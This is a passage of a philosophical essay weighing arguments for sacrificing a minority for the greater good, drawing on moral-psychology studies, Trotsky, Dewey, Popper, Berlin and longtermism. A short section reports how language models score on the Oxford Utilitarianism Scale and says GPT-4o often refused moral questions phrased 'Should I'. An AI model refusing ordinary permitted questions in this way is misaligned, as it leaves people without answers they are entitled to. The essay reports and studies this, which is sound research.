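Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested whether people who approve of sacrificing someone for the greater good are motivated by impartial concern for others. In the first study, 194 Americans judged four sacrificial dilemmas and filled in personality questionnaires. Approval of the sacrifices correlated at 0.29 with psychopathy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The psychopathy questionnaire measured callous and selfish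 attitudes in ordinary people, not patients. The correlation with empathic concern, or sympathy for others, was −0.14, just short of statistical significance. People who approved of the sacrifices also tended to be more lenient about dishonesty at work, such as an executive padding an expense account by about $3,000 a year, with a correlation of 0.25.

A sincere utilitarian might also break ordinary rules about property, so leniency about expenses does not prove much. The researchers therefore looked for signs of impartial concern, such as giving an imagined bonus to a charity for people in poor countries. People who approved of the sacrifices showed no more of this concern than others, even after the researchers controlled for antisocial tendencies.

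A standard dilemma can't show whether a person approves of harm because of a weak aversion to it or a strong concern for outcomes. In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published a way to separate the two, using ten dilemmas with two versions each. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* gives an example in which townspeople are hiding from soldiers and a baby is about to cry. In one version, the soldiers will murder the townspeople unless someone smothers the baby. In the other, the soldiers will only force the townspeople to do hard labour. A person who cares about outcomes should reject the killing at least in the second version, whereas a person with a strong aversion to harm will reject it in both.

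The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability *U*. When it doesn't, aversion to harm leads the person to reject the killing with probability *D*. The rates of rejection are then

- *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D* when the harm does little good, and
- (1 − *U*) × *D* when it prevents a greater harm.

*U* is the first rate minus the second, and *D* is the second rate divided by 1 − *U*. Two invented people, Clara and Dan, show why this matters.

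| | Rejects harm that prevents a greater harm | Rejects harm that does little good | Concern for outcomes (*U*) | Aversion to harm (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 30% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Dan | 30% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Clara and Dan look equally utilitarian in the standard dilemmas, but Dan would usually accept the harm even when it did little good. When a politician defends a terrible sacrifice, voters could learn more by asking which sacrifices the politician would refuse.

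### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Even Clara may not be impartial in the way utilitarianism requires. She gives up nothing by preferring five strangers' lives to one, so her preference doesn't show that she would value strangers as much as herself or her family. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure this kind of impartiality separately from willingness to harm.

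The researchers began with 94 statements and asked 11 moral philosophers, including Peter Singer, Shelly Kagan and Alastair Norcross, to review them. They then asked 960 people how far they agreed with 77 of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They analysed the answers using factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. A single utilitarian attitude explained the answers very badly. The final scale, which has nine statements in two groups, fitted them much better.

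Five statements measure impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone's well-being even at a cost to oneself. One says that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure. The other four measure acceptance of instrumental harm, namely harming one innocent person to help several others, torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb, accepting innocent deaths as collateral damage, and political oppression. Collateral damage is normally a side effect, so the researchers use "instrumental harm" more loosely than philosophers do.

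The statement about oppression comes close to the reformer's argument. If a short, limited period of oppression is the only way to ensure the people's overall well-being and happiness, then "political oppression should be used". The condition includes premises 3 and 4, because the oppression will work and nothing else will, and much of premise 5, because the oppression will end. Someone could agree with the statement and still oppose every real politician who proposed such a plan, while someone else might disagree only because they doubt that oppressors stop on time.

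Answers about oppression are also the least closely tied to the attitude that the four statements share, which explains about a fifth of the variation in those answers, compared with 45 to 62 per cent for each of the other three statements. A high score for instrumental harm is therefore a weaker guide to a person's view of oppression than to their view of torture.

The researchers gave the finished scale to another 282 people, along with other questionnaires.

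| Measure | Correlation with instrumental harm | Correlation with impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.30 | −0.09 |
| Empathic concern | −0.16 | 0.33 |
| Identification with all humanity | −0.19 | 0.33 |
| Share of an imagined $100 bonus given to charity | 0.03 | 0.40 |

All of these are statistically significant except −0.09 and 0.03. The two halves of the scale correlated at only 0.14, so whether someone accepts harm for the greater good barely predicts how much they care about everyone's good.

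None of the correlations is strong enough to diagnose an individual. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that about 60% of people with above-average psychopathy scores also score above average for instrumental harm, compared with 50% if the two scores were unrelated.

People with high scores for impartial beneficence also judged the sacrifices in footbridge-style dilemmas somewhat less wrong (a correlation of −0.21 with ratings of wrongness), which fits the 2015 findings less well. Kahane and colleagues suggest that the wording may explain the difference, because the earlier dilemmas asked what "you" should do and the later ones asked about somebody else. Some people who approve of a sacrifice may therefore do so out of impartial concern.

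Among moral philosophers, acceptance of harm and equal concern for everyone do go together. In a sample of 81, over half of them graduate students, the correlation between the two halves of the scale was 0.75. Utilitarian theory derives the acceptance of harm from equal concern for everyone. Studying philosophy may teach people to make this connection, or the subject may attract people who already hold both attitudes. The correlation was about as high among graduate students (0.74) as among more senior philosophers (0.78), so it doesn't seem to grow with later experience. The researchers deliberately recruited from both utilitarian and anti-utilitarian groups, which probably made the correlation stronger than it would be among philosophers in general.

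A philosopher who defends sacrificing a minority is therefore likely to also believe that people owe a great deal to strangers. Assuming the same about a politician who uses the argument is risky, because the two attitudes are almost unrelated among the general public, though the studies did not sample politicians.

### Trust in leaders who accept harm

Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, studied how the public reacts to leaders who argue in this way. In November and December 2020 they recruited 24,809 people in 22 countries and showed them leaders' opinions on dilemmas from the Covid-19 pandemic. Removing repeat entries, people who failed attention checks and people who lived in a different country left 23,929 participants. Three of the five dilemmas were about instrumental harm:

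- whether to consider lifting a lockdown for the sake of overall well-being, despite the risk of more deaths
- whether to give young and healthy patients priority for ventilators
- whether to make people carry devices that trace their contacts

The other two were about impartial beneficence, specifically whether a country should keep its medicines and protective equipment for its own citizens or send them wherever they would do the most good.

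Participants rated how much they trusted a leader, including on unrelated issues. They also voted on which of two leaders should control a real donation to the children's charity UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. After excluding people who misunderstood a task, the researchers analysed 17,591 sets of ratings and 12,638 votes.

| Type of dilemma | Average trust in the utilitarian leader (1 to 7) | Average trust in the non-utilitarian leader (1 to 7) | Votes for the utilitarian leader |
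|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | 3.35 | 4.95 | 28% |
| Impartial beneficence | 4.51 | 3.98 | 60% |

After adjusting for participants' backgrounds and their own views on each policy, the researchers estimated that the utilitarian leader received 50 per cent of the vote in the dilemmas about impartial beneficence and 21 per cent in the others. The odds of choosing that leader were therefore almost four times as high in the dilemmas about impartial beneficence. The difference was in the same direction in all 22 countries. One of the two analyses of the vote planned in advance missed the researchers' threshold for significance, but their additional models supported the main result.

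These dilemmas are far milder than internment, and some, such as choosing who gets a ventilator, do not involve instrumental harm in the strict sense. The leaders were also anonymous and imaginary, so the study shows whom people trust with money but not who would steal it. The 2015 finding about padded expenses partly supports the voters' suspicion, though it too concerns opinions rather than conduct.

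The results give leaders a reason to talk about equal concern for everyone and keep quiet about whom they would harm. Kahane and colleagues advise utilitarians who want to win people over to play down their willingness to harm some for the greater good. This may be good advice for someone raising money for charity, but if a would-be ruler followed it, citizens would lose a warning of the harm to come, as they would under Sidgwick's secret morality.

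### Answers from language models

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the Oxford scale to 15 language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The models, which newer ones have since overtaken, were ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0 and 1.5, Gemma 1.1 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 7B and 40B, and Yi 6B and 34B. Four of them answered the statements about instrumental harm too inconsistently to interpret. Ten of the other 11 averaged below 3.31, the average for the 282 people in the original study, with GPT-4 at 2.04 and Gemini Pro 1.5 at 1.53. Most models scored above the human average for impartial beneficence.

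*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ), comparing each model alone with groups of two or three copies that discussed each dilemma. In dilemmas about harming someone directly, the odds of a higher approval rating were about 1.8 times as great after discussion. On the Oxford scale, acceptance of instrumental harm rose clearly in five of the six models. The paper also reports an overall rise in impartial beneficence, but its results for each model show clear falls in three and no clear rise in any. Earlier experiments found that human groups also accept such harm more readily than individuals do, which is worrying if a leader decides the fate of a minority with a few close advisers.

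The wording of a question can change a model's answer considerably. An earlier report said that o1-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which was not trained that way. Himmelreich (2026) followed up in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* by testing four OpenAI models. He found that GPT-4o had often refused to answer when the question began "Should I". When he asked whether turning the trolley was morally permissible, all four models tended to give the utilitarian answer. In the footbridge case, the reasoning models tended to be more utilitarian, but they often refused to answer or rejected the push. These results can help check how developers have trained a model, but a model's agreement with a moral claim is not independent evidence that the claim is true.

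### From the person to the argument

People's traits cannot settle whether the argument for sacrifice is sound either. Callous and kind leaders alike can be right or wrong about whether a plan would save a million lives. Traits matter when other people have to take a leader's word. If citizens know only that a leader accepts harming some people for the good of others, they have little reason to think he cares about those others, and so little reason to rely on his promise to use power for them. This weakens the case for premise 5 and for any estimates that rest on his word, but it does not affect premise 1, which is about what makes acts permissible.

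The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that psychology can bear on moral principles too, and that it counts against constraints. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who reject sacrifices such as the push do so mainly because of a quick emotional reaction, while people who approve rely more on deliberate reasoning.
2. The emotional reaction responds to things that don't matter morally, such as whether the harm involves physical force.
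3. A judgement that depends on such things is poor evidence of what is right.
4. So the common conviction that the push is wrong gives little support to a constraint against it.

In experiments by Greene and his colleagues, 31 per cent of participants approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, but 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by pressing a switch. In both cases, his death is the means of saving the five. Greene concludes that philosophers who defend constraints are largely inventing reasons for a feeling they already have.

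Kahane and colleagues cast doubt on the first step. In their study, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were no more willing than others to accept instrumental harm (a correlation of −0.03), while people with less empathic concern were more willing. This doesn't refute Greene, since people who enjoy thinking don't necessarily reason well about a dilemma, but it suggests that some people approve of the push because they feel less concern for others rather than because they reason more. *Sidetracked by trolleys* reports that approval also depends on whether the victims are foreigners or compatriots, and on whether the person who does the harm benefits from it. If irrelevant influences discredit the judgement that the push is wrong, they also discredit many judgements that it is right.

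The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the argument depends mainly on its second step, a moral claim that no brain scan or survey could establish. Greene can answer that almost everyone agrees physical force doesn't matter in itself, and that psychology is needed to show that it influences their judgements anyway. That is a good reason to distrust the difference between their judgements about the push and the trapdoor, but it doesn't show which one to change. People may be too squeamish about pushing, or pressing a switch may make it too easy to forget that they are killing someone.

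The second possibility is more worrying in the reformer case. A leader who signs an internment order does not push anybody and may never see the camps. People who think the order is wrong are not just recoiling from physical force, so Greene's argument gives little reason to dismiss their view. It gives the leader more reason for caution, because someone who harms people from an office may feel no alarm, however serious the harm.

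## Sacrifice for a promised future

A leader who orders a sacrifice for benefits due in a later century will never see the people who gain from it. In the reformer case, the same generation suffers the losses, enjoys the gains and finds out whether the reforms worked. Revolutionaries have often promised a larger and later benefit, a free society that will outlast everyone who suffered for it. The longer such a society would last, the easier premise 2 is to satisfy, because more people gain. But nobody can compare the promise with the results until long after the sacrifice.

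### Trotsky on ends and means

Leon Trotsky helped lead the Russian Revolution of 1917 and organised the Red Army. By 1938 he was an exile in Mexico, and Stalin was executing old Bolsheviks after show trials in Moscow. Some critics on the left said Trotsky was no better than Stalin, since both believed that the end justifies the means. Trotsky replied in the essay *Their Morals and Ours*, which the Marxist monthly The New International (1938) printed in June.

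Trotsky argued that critics who deny that ends can justify means must get their moral standards from outside human society, in effect from God. He also thought that the British utilitarians already accepted that ends can justify means, because they called an act moral if it led to the general happiness. But this principle is of little use until someone justifies the end. Trotsky's end was to increase humanity's power over nature and to abolish the power of some people over others. He wrote that a means is permissible if it "really leads to the liberation of mankind".

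Trotsky thought that this ruled out deceiving workers, staging false trials and teaching them to worship leaders, because workers could be freed only by their own efforts. He rejected assassination as a general method because he thought theory and experience showed that it could not replace a mass movement, though he would have approved of blowing up General Franco and his staff during the Spanish Civil War. In a letter of the previous year, *The Questions of Wendelin Thomas*, Trotsky (1937) had even said that falsehood and betrayal could never be appropriate means of liberating mankind.

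Trotsky's best argument in *Their Morals and Ours* was about Spain. Many of his critics supported the Republic against Franco. But nobody can fight a modern civil war without killing old people and children, as Trotsky pointed out, and the Republican government had deceived its own population to protect a session of parliament from bombs. People who thought the war better than fascism therefore already believed that some ends justify violence and lies. Trotsky also denied that the same methods are equally bad whoever uses them. He thought it contemptible to call a slave-owner who uses cunning and violence to chain a slave the moral equal of a slave who uses them to break the chains.

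He was right about both. But the slave uses force against the person who enslaves him, who is liable to it in the same way as an attacker. Trotsky was defending a 1919 decree that allowed the Soviet government to hold army commanders' relatives hostage in case the commanders betrayed it. He took full responsibility for the decree and said it had led to hardly any executions. The relatives had enslaved nobody, so the slave's right to use force does not justify threatening them.

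Irish Marxist Review, which is sympathetic to Trotsky's *Their Morals and Ours*, presents it as the most sustained attempt to show that the ruling class uses the charge of immorality as a weapon. Some accusers may have that motive, but it doesn't make the charge false, and socialists have made it too. In New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* (2023), a writer who had been a socialist for more than sixty years finds it striking that Trotsky could not name one act, such as torture or rape by soldiers, that would be wrong in all circumstances. The article also criticises the Red Terror of 1918 in Petrograd, when the Bolsheviks punished people for their class background, including some who were working with the new government.

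Victor Serge, a revolutionary who knew Trotsky, admitted in his 1940 critique, *Unpublished Manuscript on Their Morals and Ours*, that early Bolshevism already contained the germs of Stalinism. New Politics quotes his objection that Soviet territory behind the front was orderly enough for regular courts to work, with defence lawyers and, where necessary, closed hearings. If he was right, the government had a less harmful alternative to punishing people without proper trials, and premise 4 fails.

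Trotsky's account of the 1921 revolt at the Kronstadt naval base raises doubt about premise 5. He told Thomas that the sailors wanted privileged rations and that their victory could only have led to counter-revolution. According to New Politics, most Communist Party members in the garrison supported the rebels' programme. Trotsky shared political responsibility for crushing the revolt, so he had a strong motive to believe that letting it succeed would have been worse.

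### The victims of the existing order

Defenders of revolution can complain that critics count only one side's victims. Merleau-Ponty's *Humanism and Terror* (1947) was partly a reply to *Darkness at Noon*, Arthur Koestler's novel about an old Bolshevik who confesses to crimes he did not commit. Merleau-Ponty argued that people can choose only between different kinds of violence, not between violence and innocence. Liberal countries praised human dignity while fighting colonial wars and leaving workers unemployed. He wanted to judge a society by how its people actually treat one another, and Communist violence by whether it was leading to a society that would no longer need violence.

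This is a fair demand to make of defenders of the existing order, but it is hard to apply to a revolution in progress. *Revolutionary violence from Maurice Merleau-Ponty to Étienne Balibar* explains that Merleau-Ponty also thought the results of violence depend heavily on chance. If so, a judge who sentences a prisoner for the sake of the revolution can't know whether the sentence will help end violence or prolong it. An essay in The New York Review of Books objects that fighting Hitler did not commit anyone to supporting Soviet concentration camps, and that many Russians fought in the hope of a more humane order without mass terror. In *Adventures of the Dialectic* (1955), Merleau-Ponty himself gave up waiting for Soviet communism to prove its critics wrong.

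In *Ethics and Revolution*, the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1966) proposed a "historical calculus" that compares the existing society with the one that revolutionaries hope to build. Under this calculus, revolutionaries have to show that the new society is possible with the resources available and that it would use them to make people freer and happier. They then compare the revolution's victims with the people whom the existing order sacrifices in its wars and in the daily struggle for a living. In a later lecture, Marcuse (1967) spoke of what "the so-called affluent society extorts from its victims".

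Marcuse held that even a favourable calculation could not justify arbitrary violence, cruelty or indiscriminate terror, because they destroy the end that the revolution is for. His *Repressive Tolerance* treats the elimination of violence as a condition of a humane society. Cohen, in *Critical Theory*, adds that for Marcuse the better future was "a demand, not an inevitability". Marcuse therefore could not assume that history would bring the benefits.

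Utilitarians have to accept Marcuse's main point, since a death from preventable hunger counts as much as a death in a prison camp. But they should credit a revolution only with ending harms that a gentler method would not end. Suppose, setting aside the reformer's other promises, that the existing order deprives the poor of 300,000 units of well-being a year, and that the reformer's internments would destroy 2 million units but have an even chance of ending this loss. If nothing else would ever end the loss, the plan's expected gain would equal its harm after about 13 years. But if unions and elections would end the loss in ten years anyway, the plan could save at most 3 million units. At even odds, the expected gain is at most 1.5 million units, which is less than the internments would destroy.

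### Dewey's reply to Trotsky

The American philosopher John Dewey chaired the commission that cleared Trotsky of the Moscow charges in 1937. Public Seminar's *John Dewey's Encounter with Leon Trotsky* (2014) describes how, in the early 1930s, he sharply criticized American capitalism and also judged that official Communist methods were fatal to the goal Communists professed.

In *On Their Morals and Ours*, Dewey (1938) agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means, and he too rejected conscience, a special moral sense and eternal truths as foundations for morality. He therefore accepted the consequentialism in premise 1, but objected that Trotsky did not apply it consistently.

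Dewey then separated two meanings of the word "end". One is the end in view, the idea of a result that guides someone's action, as the idea of a house guides a builder. The other is the result the action produces. He held that only the actual result can justify the means, and that the saying "the end justifies the means" has a bad name because people use it about the end in view. They are so sure they are working for liberation that they stop asking what their methods will produce. Their sincerity makes no difference, because the question is what evidence they have that their methods will work.

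If consequences determine whether a method is justified, a person who wants to free mankind should examine every method that might do so before judging which is best. Dewey objected that Trotsky instead derived the rules of revolutionary conduct from the laws of social development, above all from class struggle, which Trotsky called the "law of all laws". He then had no need to compare class struggle with other methods. Dewey likened him to a physician who deduces the only way to restore health from one law of biology and makes no further study of living things.

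Dewey argued that the deduction would fail even if the law were true, because a law that determines which means people use also determines the actual result, and nothing guarantees that this result will be liberation. Class struggle can also take many forms. Even if it is a law of history, people can choose between calling a strike and taking hostages only by looking at what each is likely to do. Dewey suggested that the course of the Soviet revolution was easier to understand once one saw that its leaders had deduced their methods from a supposed law of history. He did not rule out class struggle, but he asked for the same evidence in its favour as for any other method.

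Dewey attacks the usual support for premises 3 and 4 of the argument for sacrifice. A leader who believes success is historically inevitable has no reason to estimate its probability, and one who believes history allows only one route to it has no reason to look for others.

Trotsky was too busy to write the reply he had planned, so Novack (1965) answered for him in *Liberal Morality*. Novack argued that Marxists had drawn the laws of class struggle from the study of many societies rather than deducing them arbitrarily, and that people may apply well-tested knowledge without starting again each time. A lathe operator knows in advance that a wooden peg won't cut steel. Experienced trade unionists likewise know that employers will resist a wage claim, so they organise strikes instead of sending individual petitions.

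Novack's examples show why experience matters, but Dewey never denied this and said that historical evidence was relevant. Workers had seen thousands of wage disputes and knew which methods tended to win them, but nobody had seen a revolution produce a society without domination. The history of class conflict could therefore show that classes fight, but not that a particular way of fighting would free everyone. Dewey was less fair when he wrote as if Trotsky examined no consequences at all, since Trotsky had rejected assassination because of its consequences, the kind of reason Dewey wanted.

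### The living and the unborn

Dewey would allow a sacrifice if the evidence for it were good enough. Other writers object to treating living people as material for a later society, however good the evidence. The Russian radical Alexander Herzen wrote after the failed European revolutions of 1848. In a passage that Philosophy Break reproduces, he asks whether progress condemns people alive today to be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, "supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". He calls an infinitely remote goal a deception and says a goal should be closer, such as a labourer's wage or pleasure in the work itself.

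Herzen makes two separate objections. He uses the image of the caryatids to attack premise 1, because holding up the floor would be just as degrading if the dancers were certain to arrive. His remark about remote goals is directed at premise 3, since the promised gain never arrives if every generation has to suffer for the next. Neither objection applies to ordinary provision for the future. People who pay for a sewer get some benefit from it themselves, and somebody who plants an oak for their grandchildren has chosen to do so.

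Fyodor Dostoevsky isolated the first objection in *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). Ivan Karamazov asks his brother Alyosha whether he would agree to design human destiny so that everyone is happy in the end, if he could do it only by torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says he would not. Ivan also asks whether people could accept happiness on those terms and remain happy forever, and Alyosha again says no.

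Ivan's main quarrel is with a God who permits suffering for some final harmony, so he can assume what a politician would have to prove, that the happiness is certain and that there is no other way to reach it. Anyone who agrees with Alyosha therefore has to reject premise 1. A threshold deontologist may disagree with Alyosha, since lasting happiness for all mankind would meet almost any threshold. But the example doesn't help an actual ruler, who can offer nothing like Ivan's guarantee.

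Albert Camus looked for a limit that revolutionaries could accept for their own reasons. In *The Rebel* (1951), he argues that slaves who revolt claim a dignity that belongs to everyone, not only better treatment for themselves. If they then treat other lives as expendable, they deny the value that justified the revolt. Camus reversed the usual maxim, arguing that the means have to justify the end. He admired the Russian terrorist Kaliayev, who in *The Just Assassins* refuses to throw his bomb because two children are in the Grand Duke's carriage.

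This too challenges premise 1, although Camus also distrusted anyone who claimed to know where history was going. His limit is not very exact. Kaliayev kills the Grand Duke two days later, and Camus thinks he can do so only by giving up his own life in return. That may show that Kaliayev takes the killing seriously, but it doesn't explain why the Grand Duke was a permissible target. The limit applies more clearly to the reformer's prisoners. Most of them have no more power over anyone than the children in the carriage, and the reformer claims to act for the dignity of all citizens.

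### Plans for a perfect society

The philosopher Karl Popper objected mainly to the method of planning for a distant ideal. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society according to a blueprint, with piecemeal engineering, which tackles the worst evils one at a time. A government that changes one thing, such as unemployment insurance, can see what happens and correct its mistakes, but if it changes everything at once, it cannot tell which change caused which result and so learns very little.

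Popper thought utopian planning also makes criticism harder to hear. Rebuilding a society takes a long time and hurts many people, so planners have to ignore most complaints, including reasonable ones. Their successors may not want the same ideal, and then the early sacrifices were for nothing. These points count against premises 3 and 5. Popper also opposed premise 4, because people can usually agree more easily on reducing a known evil than on an ideal society, and can often reduce it without violence.

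A revolutionary may reply that some evils are too firmly established for small reforms. Popper partly answered this by allowing violence against a tyranny that makes peaceful reform impossible, provided that the violence aims only to make such reform possible. His view could therefore support a revolt that ends in free elections. The reformer's plan instead takes away the minority's freedom to give a leader power.

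Isaiah Berlin, whom Herzen influenced deeply, gave the best-known reply to the proverb that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* quotes his answer, which is that people break the eggs and get into the habit of it, yet nobody ever sees an omelette. Berlin was attacking premise 3, since the deaths are real but the promised benefit is uncertain. His remark about habit also bears on premise 5, because people who are used to sacrificing others may continue after the original reason has gone.

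Isaiah Berlin was neither a pacifist nor an absolutist, and in the passage that Philosophy Break quotes, he accepts that coercion for a short-term goal may be justified if people's situation is desperate enough. He worried much more about the belief that a perfect society is within reach. People convinced of this, he argued in *A Message to the 21st Century* (1994), must think that no sacrifice is too great to achieve it. He blamed this idea, more than fear, greed or love of power, for the great crimes of the twentieth century. However, he was not a historian, and a short credo cannot separate the influence of an idea from that of the other motives.

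Berlin also objected on philosophical grounds. He thought that no society could be perfect because the things people value conflict. Complete liberty would let the strong prey on the weak, and complete equality would require holding back the most gifted. This casts doubt on premise 2, because a leader who promises the greatest total good has to assume that liberty, equality and security can all be measured on one scale. But the case for many sacrifices does not depend on a perfect society being possible. A leader could admit that values conflict and still claim that the reforms would make life slightly better for a very long time.

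### A thousand generations

Longtermism is the view that the most important effects of many present decisions are their effects on the far future. Its defenders don't need to promise a perfect society, because so many people may live in the future. Nick Bostrom made an influential version of the argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He estimated that if people could eventually settle our local supercluster of galaxies, at least 100 trillion potential lives would be lost for each second that settlement was delayed.

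To see what such numbers do to the reformer case, suppose that successful reforms would give one unit of well-being to each of 10 million people in each of the next 1,000 generations. The gain is 10 billion units. Interning 100,000 people still costs 2 million units. Leave out the present majority for simplicity. If failure costs the future nothing, the plan has a positive expected value whenever

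10 billion × *p* > 2 million,

so a chance of success above 0.02 per cent is enough. The original plan needed about 60 per cent. Counting the present majority's possible gains and losses raises the new figure only to about 0.12 per cent.

The assumption about failure is doing most of the work here. If a failed seizure of power could do as much lasting harm as a successful one could do good, the condition becomes

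10 billion × *p* − 10 billion × (1 − *p*) > 2 million,

and the chance of success has to be greater than 50.01 per cent.

| Lasting harm if the plan fails, compared with the gain if it succeeds | Chance of success needed | Chance needed if internment cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0% |
| 1% as large | 1.01% | 0.99% |
| 10% as large | 9.11% | 9.09% |
| Half as large | 33.35% | 33.33% |
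| Equal | 50.01% | 50.00% |
| Twice as large | 66.67% | 66.67% |

The suffering of 100,000 people never changes the result by more than about 0.02 percentage points. The arithmetic therefore comes close to what Berlin feared, that no sacrifice would seem too great. If success were certain, the gain would outweigh the internment of up to 500 million people, fifty times the country's population. But the size of the future does not show that the plan would improve it. If the plan made the future worse instead, the loss would be as large as the hoped-for gain. A leader whom nobody can remove is also well placed to make a mistake last, so the first row of the table is the least believable.

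The benefits must also last. A thousand generations of 25 years each is 25,000 years, about twice as long as people have farmed. If each generation has a 1 per cent chance of permanently undoing the reforms, they will last about 100 generations on average, and the expected gain from success falls to one billion units. If the chance is 10 per cent, they will last about ten generations, and the gain falls to 100 million. The required chance of success then rises from 0.02 per cent to 2 per cent, even if failure does no lasting harm.

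Very large stakes also weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of losing humanity's whole future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to a reformer who cares about the next 25,000 years, roughly 1,000 generations. Suppose that internment has a 60 per cent chance of success, and that a peaceful campaign would take a generation longer. Waiting would lose only one generation's gain out of 1,000. If failure does no lasting harm, the campaign is better even if its chance of success is only 60.1 per cent.

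### Constraints when the stakes are enormous

Longtermists do not have to accept premise 1. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose an option that is near the best for the far future. They limit this argument to decisions where no serious constraint applies, such as which charity to give to. Someone can accept it and still think that interning innocent people is wrong.

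The combination is less stable for a threshold deontologist. If the good must be at least fifty times the harm, the reformer's 10 billion units easily meet the threshold, since they are 5,000 times the minority's loss. Even a 1 per cent chance of producing them has an expected value fifty times the loss. If every political decision may affect a thousand generations, constraints could be overridden in almost every case. Threshold deontologists can avoid this by requiring strong evidence as well as large stakes, as Nagel does, or by leaving small gains out of the total, as Voorhoeve does. A gain that is too small to count against internment remains too small even if a thousand generations each receive one.

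Peter Singer and Émile Torres have both warned about how people might use longtermism. In "The Hinge of History" (2021), Singer argued that concentrating on humanity's survival can make present problems seem almost insignificant and justify almost anything that improves the odds of survival. He compared this with how Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism. He did not think current longtermists would support atrocities, but noted that Marx had not foreseen a regime of terror acting in his name. Torres, a former supporter of longtermism, went further in essays published the same year, calling longtermism a dangerous ideology.

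These warnings concern how believers are likely to behave, so they bear mainly on premise 5. They do not show that future people matter less than present ones. The table gives Singer's worry some support, because a ruler who reads only the first row will hardly notice the prisoners. It also suggests asking such a ruler how anyone knows that failure would not harm the future.

### Tiny chances of vast gains

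A leader could concede that success is extremely unlikely and still argue that the possible benefit is large enough to justify the sacrifice. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of a good outcome, however small, can be better than a certain but modest good if the outcome is good enough. Most people find this view absurd, but Hayden Wilkinson defended it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), partly because the alternatives also have absurd results.

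One of his arguments starts with a modest good that is certain. A vastly greater good with a 99 per cent chance of happening seems better. Each further step makes the good vastly greater again and reduces its chance by another hundredth of its value. If every step is an improvement, the last option is better than the first, even though after 2,000 steps its chance of success is less than one in 500 million. A person who rejects fanaticism has to say that at some step no increase in the good could make up for a slightly smaller chance, or deny that a series of improvements always ends in something better.

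Wilkinson makes a serious argument about how to compare risks, but a ruler cannot use it to determine which plan is more likely to succeed. With a one-in-500-million chance of success, interning the minority would have a positive expected value if success were worth more than a thousand trillion units and failure did no further harm. But if the plan also had a one-in-499-million chance of causing an equally great disaster, its expected value would be negative even before counting the harm to the prisoners. No planner has evidence precise enough to tell those two chances apart.

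## Taking concentrated power in order to do good

Many leaders promise results within a few years, unlike promises about the next thousand generations, which nobody alive can check. They claim that a good ruler, free of courts, elections and a hostile press, could do more for a country than any elected government. Someone who uses this claim to justify harming a minority has to show that the gain is likely enough, that it can't be achieved with less harm, and that a ruler nobody can remove will use the power as promised.

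### The case for a benevolent ruler

The case for a benevolent ruler begins with the faults of elected governments. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, review several. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that a country has to consume less now to invest more, which makes people discontented, so voters may choose less investment and slower growth. On one account, elected governments in Brazil in the 1950s and 1960s could not stop inflation because they were printing money for a programme that mainly benefited the workers who voted for them. Industries also lobby elected politicians for tariffs that leave the country as a whole poorer. A ruler who doesn't need votes could resist all these pressures. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, quote the columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote in 2009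 that a one-party state like China's has great advantages when "a reasonably enlightened group of people" leads it.

A more cautious version of the case relies on the ruler's self-interest rather than his kindness. A dictator who owns a large share of the economy has a selfish reason to help it grow, because he gets richer when it does. But some of the models that explain good dictators by self-interest also rely on a check. One of them, by Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu, supports keeping rulers removable, because the autocrat in it governs well when a group of insiders can remove him for governing badly, and growth suffers if he makes himself too secure for them to do so.

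Unchecked power can help a reformer carry out reforms, but it also makes it easier to break promises. In the earlier calculation, the reformer had an 85 per cent chance of success at each of three steps (winning power, keeping the promise and making the reforms work), and an overall chance of 61 per cent. Suppose that ruling without a parliament raises the chance that the reforms work to 95 per cent but lowers the chance that the reformer keeps the promise to 70 per cent. The overall chance then drops to about 57 per cent, and the plan has an expected loss of about 0.7 million units.

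### Mill's reply

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He first argued that a good despot would need extraordinary abilities. Such a ruler would have to find enough hours in the day to follow in detail what every branch of government was doing in every district, or else be able to find many honest and able officials and a few people fit to supervise them. Mill doubted that anyone capable of this would agree to it, except to escape intolerable evils and prepare for something better.

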